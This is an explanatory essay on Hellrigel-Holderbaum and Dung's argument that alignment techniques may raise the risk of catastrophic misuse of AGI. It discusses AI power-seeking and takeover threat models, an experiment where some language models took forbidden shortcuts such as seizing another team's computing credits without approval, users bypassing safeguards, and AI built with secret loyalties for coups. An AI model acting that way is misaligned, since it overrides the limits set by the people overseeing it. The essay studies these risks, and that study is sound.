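# Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung on catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI

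## The paper and the two catastrophes it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or surpass people across the full range of mental work. Much of the worry about AGI is that it might pursue goals its makers did not intend and be too capable for them to stop. AI alignment is the field that tries to prevent this by giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, and leading AI companies treat it as a main route to safe AI. A less common worry is that alignment might succeed, because an aligned AGI would faithfully serve its controllers whatever their goals, and some of them might seek domination.

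In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) compare these two worries and ask whether work that reduces one increases the other. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this depends on the techniques and the people who use them, so better techniques or governance could change it.

Both authors are philosophers at German universities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum is a PhD candidate at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). According to FAU's *Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum* page, he works on concepts such as goals, agency and planning, which writers on AI risk often use but rarely examine. Dung is a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum who has written on animal consciousness, artificial consciousness and AI risk. They contributed equally to the paper, posted it as a preprint in June 2025, and published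 it in *Philosophical Studies* the same year.

### AGI, alignment and catastrophe

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI" to mean future AI agents, possibly with robot bodies, that are superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. The definition includes the ability to plan. It also implies great power, since an AGI could work out how to do anything that a group of very capable people could. The paper is about what would follow if someone built an AGI, though one can doubt that anyone will.

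Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "aligned" in a narrow sense, for an AI that tries to do what its designers or users want. More exactly, alignment is a correspondence between the AI's goals and those of some person or group, which they call the alignment target. The target might be a company's engineers, the paying users, or all of humanity. A misaligned AI has goals that diverge from those of its target.

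This definition of alignment doesn't require the target's goals to be good. An AGI that carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned, because the dictator is its target. Aligned AI can therefore cause a catastrophe, though this will sound like a contradiction to the many people who use "aligned" to mean ethical or good for the world.

In *Against racing to AGI*, released a month later, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the word "catastrophic" for risks of at least 100 million deaths, whether from one event or several connected ones, or of something morally about as bad. Misuse that killed relatively few people could therefore still qualify, for example if a regime used AGI to subjugate most of the world.

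### The dilemma

If AGI is misaligned, it may disempower or destroy humanity (the takeover catastrophe). If it is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to subjugate everyone else or do comparable harm (the misuse catastrophe). Alignment work appears to reduce the risk of takeover but increase the risk of misuse.

The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows from the concept of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this does not follow from the concept alone. They also do not regard the dilemma as strict, because alignment comes in degrees and some misaligned systems may pose a comparatively low risk of takeover. They defend a tradeoff in which, other things being equal, more alignment means less risk of takeover and more risk of misuse.

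The tradeoff exists only if misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI are both dangerous. If misaligned AGI were harmless, anyone worried about misuse could stop aligning AI and lose only its usefulness. So although the paper's work on misuse is more original, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first have to defend the older and more contested claim that misaligned AGI is dangerous.

### Why misaligned AGI might seek power

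The usual argument starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has no interest in people. But more computers, energy and money would help it calculate more digits, and anyone able to switch it off would threaten the project. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the pi example, gave the name instrumental convergence to the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these intermediate goals under the heading of power.

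The rest of the argument is roughly the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give in their paper on racing. Developers may by default create AGI whose goals conflict with human values. Such a system may learn to seek power because power serves those goals. Since it is by definition more capable than people, it may plausibly succeed, and humanity would then lose control of its future.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin attacks the step from "resources are useful" to "extreme resources are useful". Sharadin begins by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely than it would be under some baseline, such as doing nothing. But suppose a job applicant will be hired only by sitting still. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't make the goal more likely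 than it is given doing nothing. Sharadin finds similar trouble with two other baselines and concludes that promotion is always a comparison between particular actions. Doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given the first than given the second.

Bostrom's claim looks much weaker in this form. Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if an AI has to choose between those two options, which would rarely happen. The more worrying claim is that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones, and that is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a million dollars would work against the goal of belonging to the middle class.

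Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply relies on the difference between closed-ended and open-ended goals. Buying gum is a closed-ended goal because once the buyer has the gum, further resources add nothing. A system that aims at as much profit as possible has an open-ended goal. It can always do better with more resources, so extreme power serves it better than moderate power. The two grant that AGI with closed-ended goals may be less inclined to seek extreme power than people sometimes assume, and they list research on keeping goals closed-ended among the ways to reduce takeover risk without adding to misuse risk.

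Sharadin considers a related reply, that a large share of the goals we can expect a superintelligence to have would require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that the reply abandons what made Bostrom's argument striking, its promise of a frightening conclusion with no assumptions about what the AI wants. The second point is correct but has limited force against Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who do not need a result that covers every possible mind. They need only show that somebody could plausibly build a powerful AGI with a misaligned, open-ended goal, and people set one another open-ended goals constantly (raise revenue, reduce disease, win the war). Sharadin's first point is harder to dismiss, because the danger now depends on which goals training produces and how strongly the system pursues them against its other goals. Sharadin suspects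 that any reason an AI had to seek extreme resources would be very weak.

### How far the theory predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to find out how much of the convergence idea holds in a formal model. The agent in the model moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events, and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility over the final outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with such random utilities is more likely than not to pursue it.

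Power passes this test, on several definitions and to different degrees. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, neither of two options offers more power in the relevant sense, so instrumental convergence doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. It is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This helps Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, since AGI as they define it is about the most likely candidate for such power. Still, Tarsney claims only to partly vindicate one premise of the wider argument for catastrophe, without committing to the argument as a whole.

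Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, but real systems may not work like that. An AI might instead act on learned habits, each triggered by its own context, without any overall plan that power could advance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this objection seriously, but reply that AGI is commonly defined as being able to plan, a definition they share, and that we should expect a system that can plan to notice how power could help it. Habits can also favour power, and some human power-seeking may work this way. They still accept that a system made mostly of such habits could be misaligned and pose less risk of takeover.

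In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author challenge part of Bostrom's list of convergent goals. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its current goals. If they are right, there is one less reason to expect an AGI to resist attempts to change its goals, though the case for expecting it to acquire resources does not depend on this argument.

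### Danger without a prediction

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also offer an argument for readers who reject instrumental convergence altogether. They ask us to imagine learning that superintelligent extraterrestrials with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity are about to arrive on Earth. In this scenario, every theoretical argument that tries to predict the visitors' goals is flawed, so we don't know whether they come in peace. Few people would find this reassuring. They suggest that misaligned AGI would put us in a similar position. Humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals an AGI could have, especially unaligned ones, would be bad for us.

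It is a good argument against complacency, but it gives no probability, and it is persuasive partly because the visitors are so alien. An AGI trained on human writing by people trying to make it useful might go wrong in smaller ways. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point about degree. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to worry about it. To attempt a takeover, an AI must be willing to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get what it wants. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for nearly everything a person might want. Most people still would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about others and about the law. So even if power is useful to an AI, it does not follow that the AI would do anything to seize it.

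Thorstad doubts that the familiar examples of AI going wrong come close to this level, since many involve very simple systems. One such system learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open with them. Language models interpret instructions far better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was by then well behind the best models, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how they act when they have a task to finish and a forbidden shortcut is available.

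Dung has since helped run an experiment on roughly that question. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a useful shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take another team's credits without the required approval. The researchers ran each task under eight conditions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

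Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it less often if it didn't help with the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

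Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they say their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence. The tasks were short and the models were far from AGI in the paper's sense, so the low overall rate is not very reassuring either. The experiment does weaken the claim that a model that can explain a rule will follow it when the rule blocks the goal.

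Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the takeover argument is credible, not that they have established that a misaligned AGI would seek power. They think the objections do not rebut the argument, and that this is enough to treat misaligned AGI as a catastrophic risk. Readers who side with Sharadin or Thorstad can take the paper's conclusions as conditional on misaligned AGI being dangerous. If it is, many of the techniques for making AGI safer may also make it easier to misuse. The case that misuse is a risk depends much less on a theory of what goals AGI would develop, because the people in control supply the goals.

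## Why human control of AGI would not make it safe

Governments often describe safe AI as AI that people control. Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Chinese account of the talks, quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, presents the call for human control as Xi's own and not as an agreed text. Thorbecke adds that Beijing has its own reason to want this control, since autonomous machines could threaten the party's hold on power.

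The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans should have control or what they may do with it. For example, an AGI that perfectly obeyed a government would be under human control even if the government used it to suppress all dissent.

### From obedience to domination

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from what a long plan requires. Suppose a general wants to use AGI to take over a country. The AGI might have to recruit allies, move money, disrupt communications and keep all of this secret for months, and the general could check very little of the work. If the AGI had other goals, it might abandon the plan at any stage or use it for a different purpose. So the general needs an AGI aligned with the general well enough, and for long enough, to finish the job. Someone who wanted only destruction might not need as much alignment.

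An AGI that obeys its controllers lets them use its abilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stipulate that AGI would be capable of dominating humanity, so the people it obeys could dominate humanity too. They think anyone who accepts that a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity should accept this too, because the abilities are the same in both cases and only the source of the goals is different.

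Some people who control an AGI will have bad goals, or acquire them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human could be trusted with this much power. Even goals that are thoughtless rather than malicious could do great harm when a system this capable pursues them. Giving more people access to an AGI would not remove the danger, since a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

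This argument conflicts with the view, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, either we fail to align AI and humanity loses control for good, or we succeed and then use AI to solve our other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, listing the risk of a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" separately from the risk of a takeover by AI.

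### Friederich's version

Friederich (2023) had already made a stronger claim in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*. The paper defines an aligned AGI as one that always tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is, so its power becomes theirs. Friederich thinks that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AGI could have far more power than any present technology provides, including nuclear weapons.

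Friederich describes several ways this could end in catastrophe. In the military scenarios, operators use AGI as a weapon. It could be more useful than a large nuclear arsenal because they could aim it much more precisely. It might also give them the destructive force of such an arsenal indirectly, by manipulating or displacing the people who control existing warheads.

In the totalitarian scenarios, a dictator or a small group uses AGI to make its rule permanent. Past dictatorships have had to worry about revolts, foreign enemies and the death of the dictator. With AGI, surveillance and automated control of citizens might eliminate opposition at home, and military superiority might eliminate threats from abroad or even make the dictator ruler of the world. Friederich also suggests, while calling it speculative, that AGI could speed up research on life extension and so postpone the struggle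 over succession.

In the remaining scenarios, the operators lose control of the AGI. A dictator might give an aligned AGI more and more autonomy because it deals with threats more efficiently than the dictator can. The dictator could eventually hand over most of their power, willingly or not, and be unable to get it back. Misuse could therefore lead to an AI takeover, which alignment was supposed to prevent.

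Friederich calls each of these scenarios extremely speculative, but argues that if someone develops aligned AGI, some very serious misuse with lasting global consequences will probably happen eventually, and may be inevitable. Even if the first operators are benevolent and use AGI to reduce poverty or prevent pandemics, power could corrupt them, and sooner or later other people will replace them.

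Friederich borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which come from moving from one state of affairs to another, and state risks, which last as long as a state of affairs does. On this view, misalignment is mainly a transition risk. It may be very high at first, but it falls to almost nothing once people know how to align AGI and do so. Misuse is mainly a state risk, because the threat remains for as long as aligned AGI exists.

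A small state risk can add up to a large one over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophic misuse is 1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is then 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays at 1%. If institutions improved quickly enough at preventing misuse, the total risk could stay low however long AGI existed. Friederich's "perhaps inevitable" therefore depends on a pessimistic view of how well societies would adapt.

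Friederich also draws too sharp a contrast between the two risks. In their paper on racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a later, more powerful AGI might be dangerously misaligned even if the first is safe enough. They agree that people might prevent misuse for some time and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge change. If they are right, both risks can persist, and solving alignment once would not permanently remove even the risk of takeover.

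### Why the definition proves less than it seems to

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligned AGI is dangerous but deny that this follows from what "aligned" means. They restate Friederich's worry as the claim that if an AGI is aligned with a target A, any group within A can use it to benefit themselves at the expense of everyone outside A. The AGI gives no weight to the outsiders' aims, so there is no limit to how badly the outsiders might fare.

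But A could include every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally. An AGI aligned with A would then take all of their interests into account, so it could be aligned without being a tool for some people to use against others. The definition alone therefore doesn't show that alignment leads to misuse.

This disagreement is partly about the definition of "alignment". Friederich defines it as alignment with an AGI's operators, while the reply uses it to mean alignment with everyone. Friederich allows that people who use the word more broadly might apply it to the paper's own proposal, an AGI that no operator commands. But the reply also shows that an AGI could in principle be safe from takeover without serving a small group.

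It is less clear that aligning an AGI with everyone would be safe in practice. People want incompatible things, and including everyone does not settle how much weight each person gets. An AGI that simply followed the majority could do terrible things to a minority, even though the minority was included. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that sufficiently inclusive alignment might avoid misuse.

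Alignment also comes in degrees, since an AI's goals can match those of its target more or less closely. Partial alignment might help, because an AGI could be aligned well enough that it never tries to disempower humanity, but not well enough for anyone to rely on it in a plot to seize power. But a partially aligned AGI could also remain likely to attempt a takeover while obeying often enough for someone to use it once with catastrophic results.

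How long alignment lasts matters too. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its target's goals now, whether or not they still match later. It is dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match when the target's goals change. This could be because the AI has a general goal of doing whatever the target wants at the time, or because some reliable process keeps updating its goals.

Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone who wants to misuse AGI, because a complicated plan changes over time and the AGI has to change with it. Static alignment makes catastrophic misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the controllers' goals may stay the same for long enough to carry out the plan. It also brings back the risk of takeover, because the AGI becomes misaligned if its controllers' goals change and its own don't.

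Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current methods produce dynamic or static alignment. Developers train language models to follow whatever instructions they receive, which looks dynamic, but also to conform to a particular set of human preferences, which looks static. The two authors think only empirical research can show which matters more.

An imaginary company illustrates these distinctions. It builds an AGI and aligns it with its nine directors, so the AGI considers customers, competitors and the public only as far as the directors care about them. At first the directors want to make money within the law. Two years later, a party that would break up the company is about to win an election, and the directors decide to rig the vote. If the AGI is dynamically aligned, it helps them. If it is statically aligned, it sticks to making money lawfully and the plan fails. The directors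 then have a superhuman system that no longer shares their goals. The voters are lucky here, but they would not be if the AGI's original goal had been dangerous.

Now suppose that, before any of this happens, a regulator makes the company align the AGI with everyone. Since that includes the voters, the AGI has reason to refuse when the directors ask it to rig the election. But three engineers have the access they need to retrain the AGI, and they align it with only themselves, excluding even the directors.

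The engineers can do this with the same methods that the company used to align the AGI. An AGI that cared about everyone might resist, but developers have a reason to build systems that accept retraining, since otherwise they couldn't correct their own mistakes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that in practice all moral patients may face misuse, whether or not the original target included them. This brings them much closer to Friederich's conclusion, but their reason is that people can change an AI's goals, which better technology or tighter control of access could make harder.

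### How much power AGI would give its controllers

All of this assumes that AGI could dominate humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a related assumption more critically in their paper on racing. People who want their country to build AGI first usually expect it to provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that catastrophic misuse could happen *if* AGI provides such an advantage, but they doubt that the first to build AGI would get one.

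Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. An actor with level-30 AI might be able to overpower one with level-15 AI, but not necessarily one with level-29 AI. If progress is fairly continuous, the leader has to get far ahead of its competitors, which may be difficult. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, making it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up. Competitors can also train their own models on the leader's outputs. Even a large lead in software might not quickly become a military lead, because armies need many weapons and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

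Current leads appear to be small. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, while people once assumed it was more than a year. This is only a rough guide to the future, because a three-month lead would matter much more if AI began to improve much faster.

A competitor that falls behind can also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale. A company at the highest level can withstand the most serious operations of well-resourced states, but AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. If theft fails, a state that fears domination might sabotage the leader's data centres or even attack them with missiles.

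The best reason to expect a large lead anyway is a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each system quickly helps create a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a person or group would have to stay in control of the AI to have a decisive strategic advantage, and that such rapid development makes losing control more likely. They regard none of these points as conclusive. For example, AI might help companies secure their models, and algorithmic improvements might build on one another until the leader was far ahead.

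These doubts are compatible with the misuse paper's stipulation, because an AGI might be able to dominate a humanity that had nothing like it but not a rival whose own AGI was only slightly worse. The doubts do weaken the scenario in which a single group builds AGI and soon rules the world.

They are less reassuring for people who live under a government that has AGI. If the citizens have no comparable system, their government may be able to subjugate them without any lead over other governments. Theft reduces the leader's advantage, but only by giving another group a powerful model that it can retrain for its own purposes.

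### Whether rivals would check one another

If nobody gains a decisive advantage, several operators of aligned AGI might keep one another in check. Friederich considers this possibility, which Bostrom calls a multipolar scenario. Some operators might establish dictatorships at home, but the others could limit how far those dictatorships spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend moving in this direction by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and by ensuring that many parties continue to have access to frontier AI.

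Friederich doubts that such a balance would be stable and thinks it might even make military use of AGI more likely. Nuclear deterrence, the obvious comparison, is itself fragile, and it works as well as it does partly because using a nuclear weapon crosses a clear line that everyone can recognize. A hostile use of AGI might instead consist of many covert actions that the attacker could deny. Deterrence is hard when the victim can't be sure that an attack has taken place or who was behind it.

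A balance between states would also do little to protect democracy within them. A country could restrict its most powerful AGI to elected leaders and set strict rules about how they may use it and when they must hand it over. But if the AGI is aligned with a leader who decides to break the rules, it will not resist. Friederich compares it to an army or police force that puts the leader's intentions above the law. Other people would have to stop the leader, and might fail because the leader would have the AGI.

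Spreading AGI more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate but increases the number of people who might misuse it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether AGI makes it easier to attack or to defend. A malicious operator might do only limited damage if operators could reliably block one another's attacks, but if one attack could kill millions of people before anyone could respond, every additional operator would add to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the balance between attack and defence still unknown even in cybersecurity, where people already have some experience using AI for both.

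## Who could misuse aligned AGI, and how

How someone could misuse an AGI depends on their access to it. A customer who can only type requests has to work within the company's limits, while an engineer who can retrain the system can change them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore divide potential misusers into users, who instruct an AI that others have built, and designers, who build the AI and can alter its goals or behaviour.

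Outsiders might also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Thieves with enough computing power would be in roughly the same position as the model's designers, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't analyse them separately. They still consider theft a serious threat, because training a leading model already cost about $100 million by 2024, which gives thieves a strong incentive, and even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches.

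Users can gain some of a designer's power without stealing anything. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and others publish the weights for anyone to download.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers "the most straightforward scenario", though they don't rank the groups that could misuse aligned AGI. Designers can remove safeguards that users would have to get around. But there are far more users than designers, and some users very likely have bad intentions. Some also work for states, so a company can't assume that only amateurs will try to get around its safeguards.

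### Three ways to shape an AI's behaviour

Whether alignment makes misuse easier depends on what alignment techniques do in practice. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a language model and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

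Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works regardless of what the human evaluators prefer. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and RLHF is one of their examples. A company that wanted to promote an ideology could recruit only evaluators who shared it and tell them which answers to reward.

Constitutional AI is a variation in which an AI provides the feedback. Developers write a list of principles, and a model uses it to criticise and revise answers and to judge which ones are better. Rewriting the list takes less work than recruiting people and collecting new ratings, so it becomes easier to align an AI with good or bad principles. When Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, they acknowledged that it lowers the barrier to training AI that behaves as its creators intend,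 and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then insert those patterns while the model is running to make its answers more honest. They can also insert patterns that make the model more deceptive or more inclined to seek power.

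Using RLHF or constitutional AI requires the ability to retrain the model, through either its weights or a fine-tuning service the company offers. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only designers have unless the weights are public or stolen. An ordinary customer has neither kind of access and has to look for requests that get past the safeguards.

Ball and Hackemann discuss two further methods. A developer can filter the original training data so that a model never learns about an event, but this is very expensive because it means training a new model from scratch. Or the developer can edit the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. That costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but leaves the model's underlying knowledge unchanged.

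### Why weak safeguards are only part of the problem

Companies typically use RLHF and constitutional AI to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A harmless model, in this sense, refuses dangerous requests even when the user insists. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this protection is shallow, because users regularly bypass it and a little further training can remove it. They point out that no AI company has prevented misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts.

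Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also acknowledge that a technique can fail to prevent misuse without making it more likely. For the stronger claim, that alignment techniques can make misuse more likely, they argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to everyone, including attackers. Harmlessness training is meant to stop people from using the model to cause harm, but if it fails, the model is still useful to attackers.

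This seems right about what the techniques do, but it leaves open how much alignment *research* adds to the danger. Companies would look for ways to make models follow instructions even if nobody worried about safety, because customers pay for models that do.

### Biological weapons

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main example of catastrophic misuse by users is a biological attack. Groups of very capable people can make biological weapons, so AGI as the paper defines it could too. If users can still get past its safeguards, someone with bad intentions will probably succeed eventually. The same reasoning applies to other weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

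The early evidence about language models was mixed. In 2023, Soice and colleagues reported preliminary signs that the models could make dangerous pathogens more accessible. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues at RAND and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI each compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, neither study found a significant difference in how viable the groups' plans for a biological attack were. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

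A common objection is that making a biological weapon takes not only a good plan but also laboratory skill, much of which people learn by doing, and equipment that most would-be attackers can't get. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

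Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in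 both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

AI helped much more with work that people can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and up to 13 hours for the hardest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

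Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the best available help. Both experiments are therefore an uncertain guide to AGI, which might need much less from its user. It could ask for the information it needed, notice the user's mistakes and do most of the planning itself. It might even do the physical work, if it controlled capable robots.

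*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices could miss a substantial danger from this much smaller group.

Developers' own assessments are also inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection notes that the result was not statistically significant. It also measured only the *additional* risk from releasing Beam, which can be low even if both models are dangerous.

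Other companies emphasise refusals. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta reported that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to bioweapons. Refusals at that rate would deter many casual users, but a determined user can try again after being refused.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a lack of laboratory skill and equipment may prevent current language models from making biological weapons widely accessible. They reply that AGI would by definition have the necessary abilities. This answers the objection about skill well, at least if AGI can teach people or direct robots, but it answers the objection about equipment less well. An AGI that knew exactly what to do would still need materials and a place to work, and governments can restrict access to those. It might find ways around the restrictions, but that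 would take extra steps, which someone might notice.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence of actual misuse by users is better in cybersecurity. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Their attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent.

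This shows that it is hard to keep a dual-use tool with its intended users, and that a company's safeguards may not matter much if attackers can turn to an open model. But the agency said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point earlier in November. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that Horne expected many more incidents because AI could find and exploit long-neglected vulnerabilities on a huge scale, not because it had invented new forms of attack.

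Ordinary cybercrime of this kind is far from a misuse catastrophe, but the mechanism is the same. People with bad goals use a capable and obedient system to do more of what they already do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention that a catastrophe might also build gradually, as people misuse many increasingly capable systems more often and more severely. A few months of rising attacks are too little evidence to tell whether this is happening.

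### Governments and companies

Designers can misuse AI without breaking into a system, and governments can force them to. Ball and Hackemann's clearest case is China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values". China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

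A developer can train a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen the same way it trains one to refuse questions about bombs, by collecting examples of forbidden requests and training the model to decline them. A technique that works better for bombs will usually work better for Tiananmen too.

A company's owner can act without government pressure. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon changed, and at one point it promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from edits to its system prompt. Some of these edits, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler, which xAI presumably did not intend.

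Grok's behaviour illustrates the tradeoff. Musk had complete access to the model but used a crude method, so the results were embarrassing and easy to notice. A more precise alignment technique would have made Grok safer in one respect, by making it less likely to praise Hitler, but would also have let its owner more subtly change the information it gave millions of people.

Alignment techniques let a government keep a useful model and remove only the parts that threaten it. Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments don't need these techniques to censor AI because they can ban the models they dislike. China does keep Western models out, but a ban also deprives the country of whatever those models are good for. Laws and courts offer more protection in liberal democracies, though Ball and Hackemann note that the US constitutional right to free speech might protect a company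 that manipulates its own model.

Censorship is a serious harm, but none of these cases comes close to the death toll or subjugation that would count as a catastrophe. They show only that governments and owners already use alignment techniques for their own political ends.

### AI-enabled coups

A group normally needs many other people to cooperate if it is to seize a country. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. The totalitarian scenarios that Friederich describes could begin this way.

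Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main sources of danger. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that an army or government adopts AI that seems to serve it but would side with someone else in a crisis.

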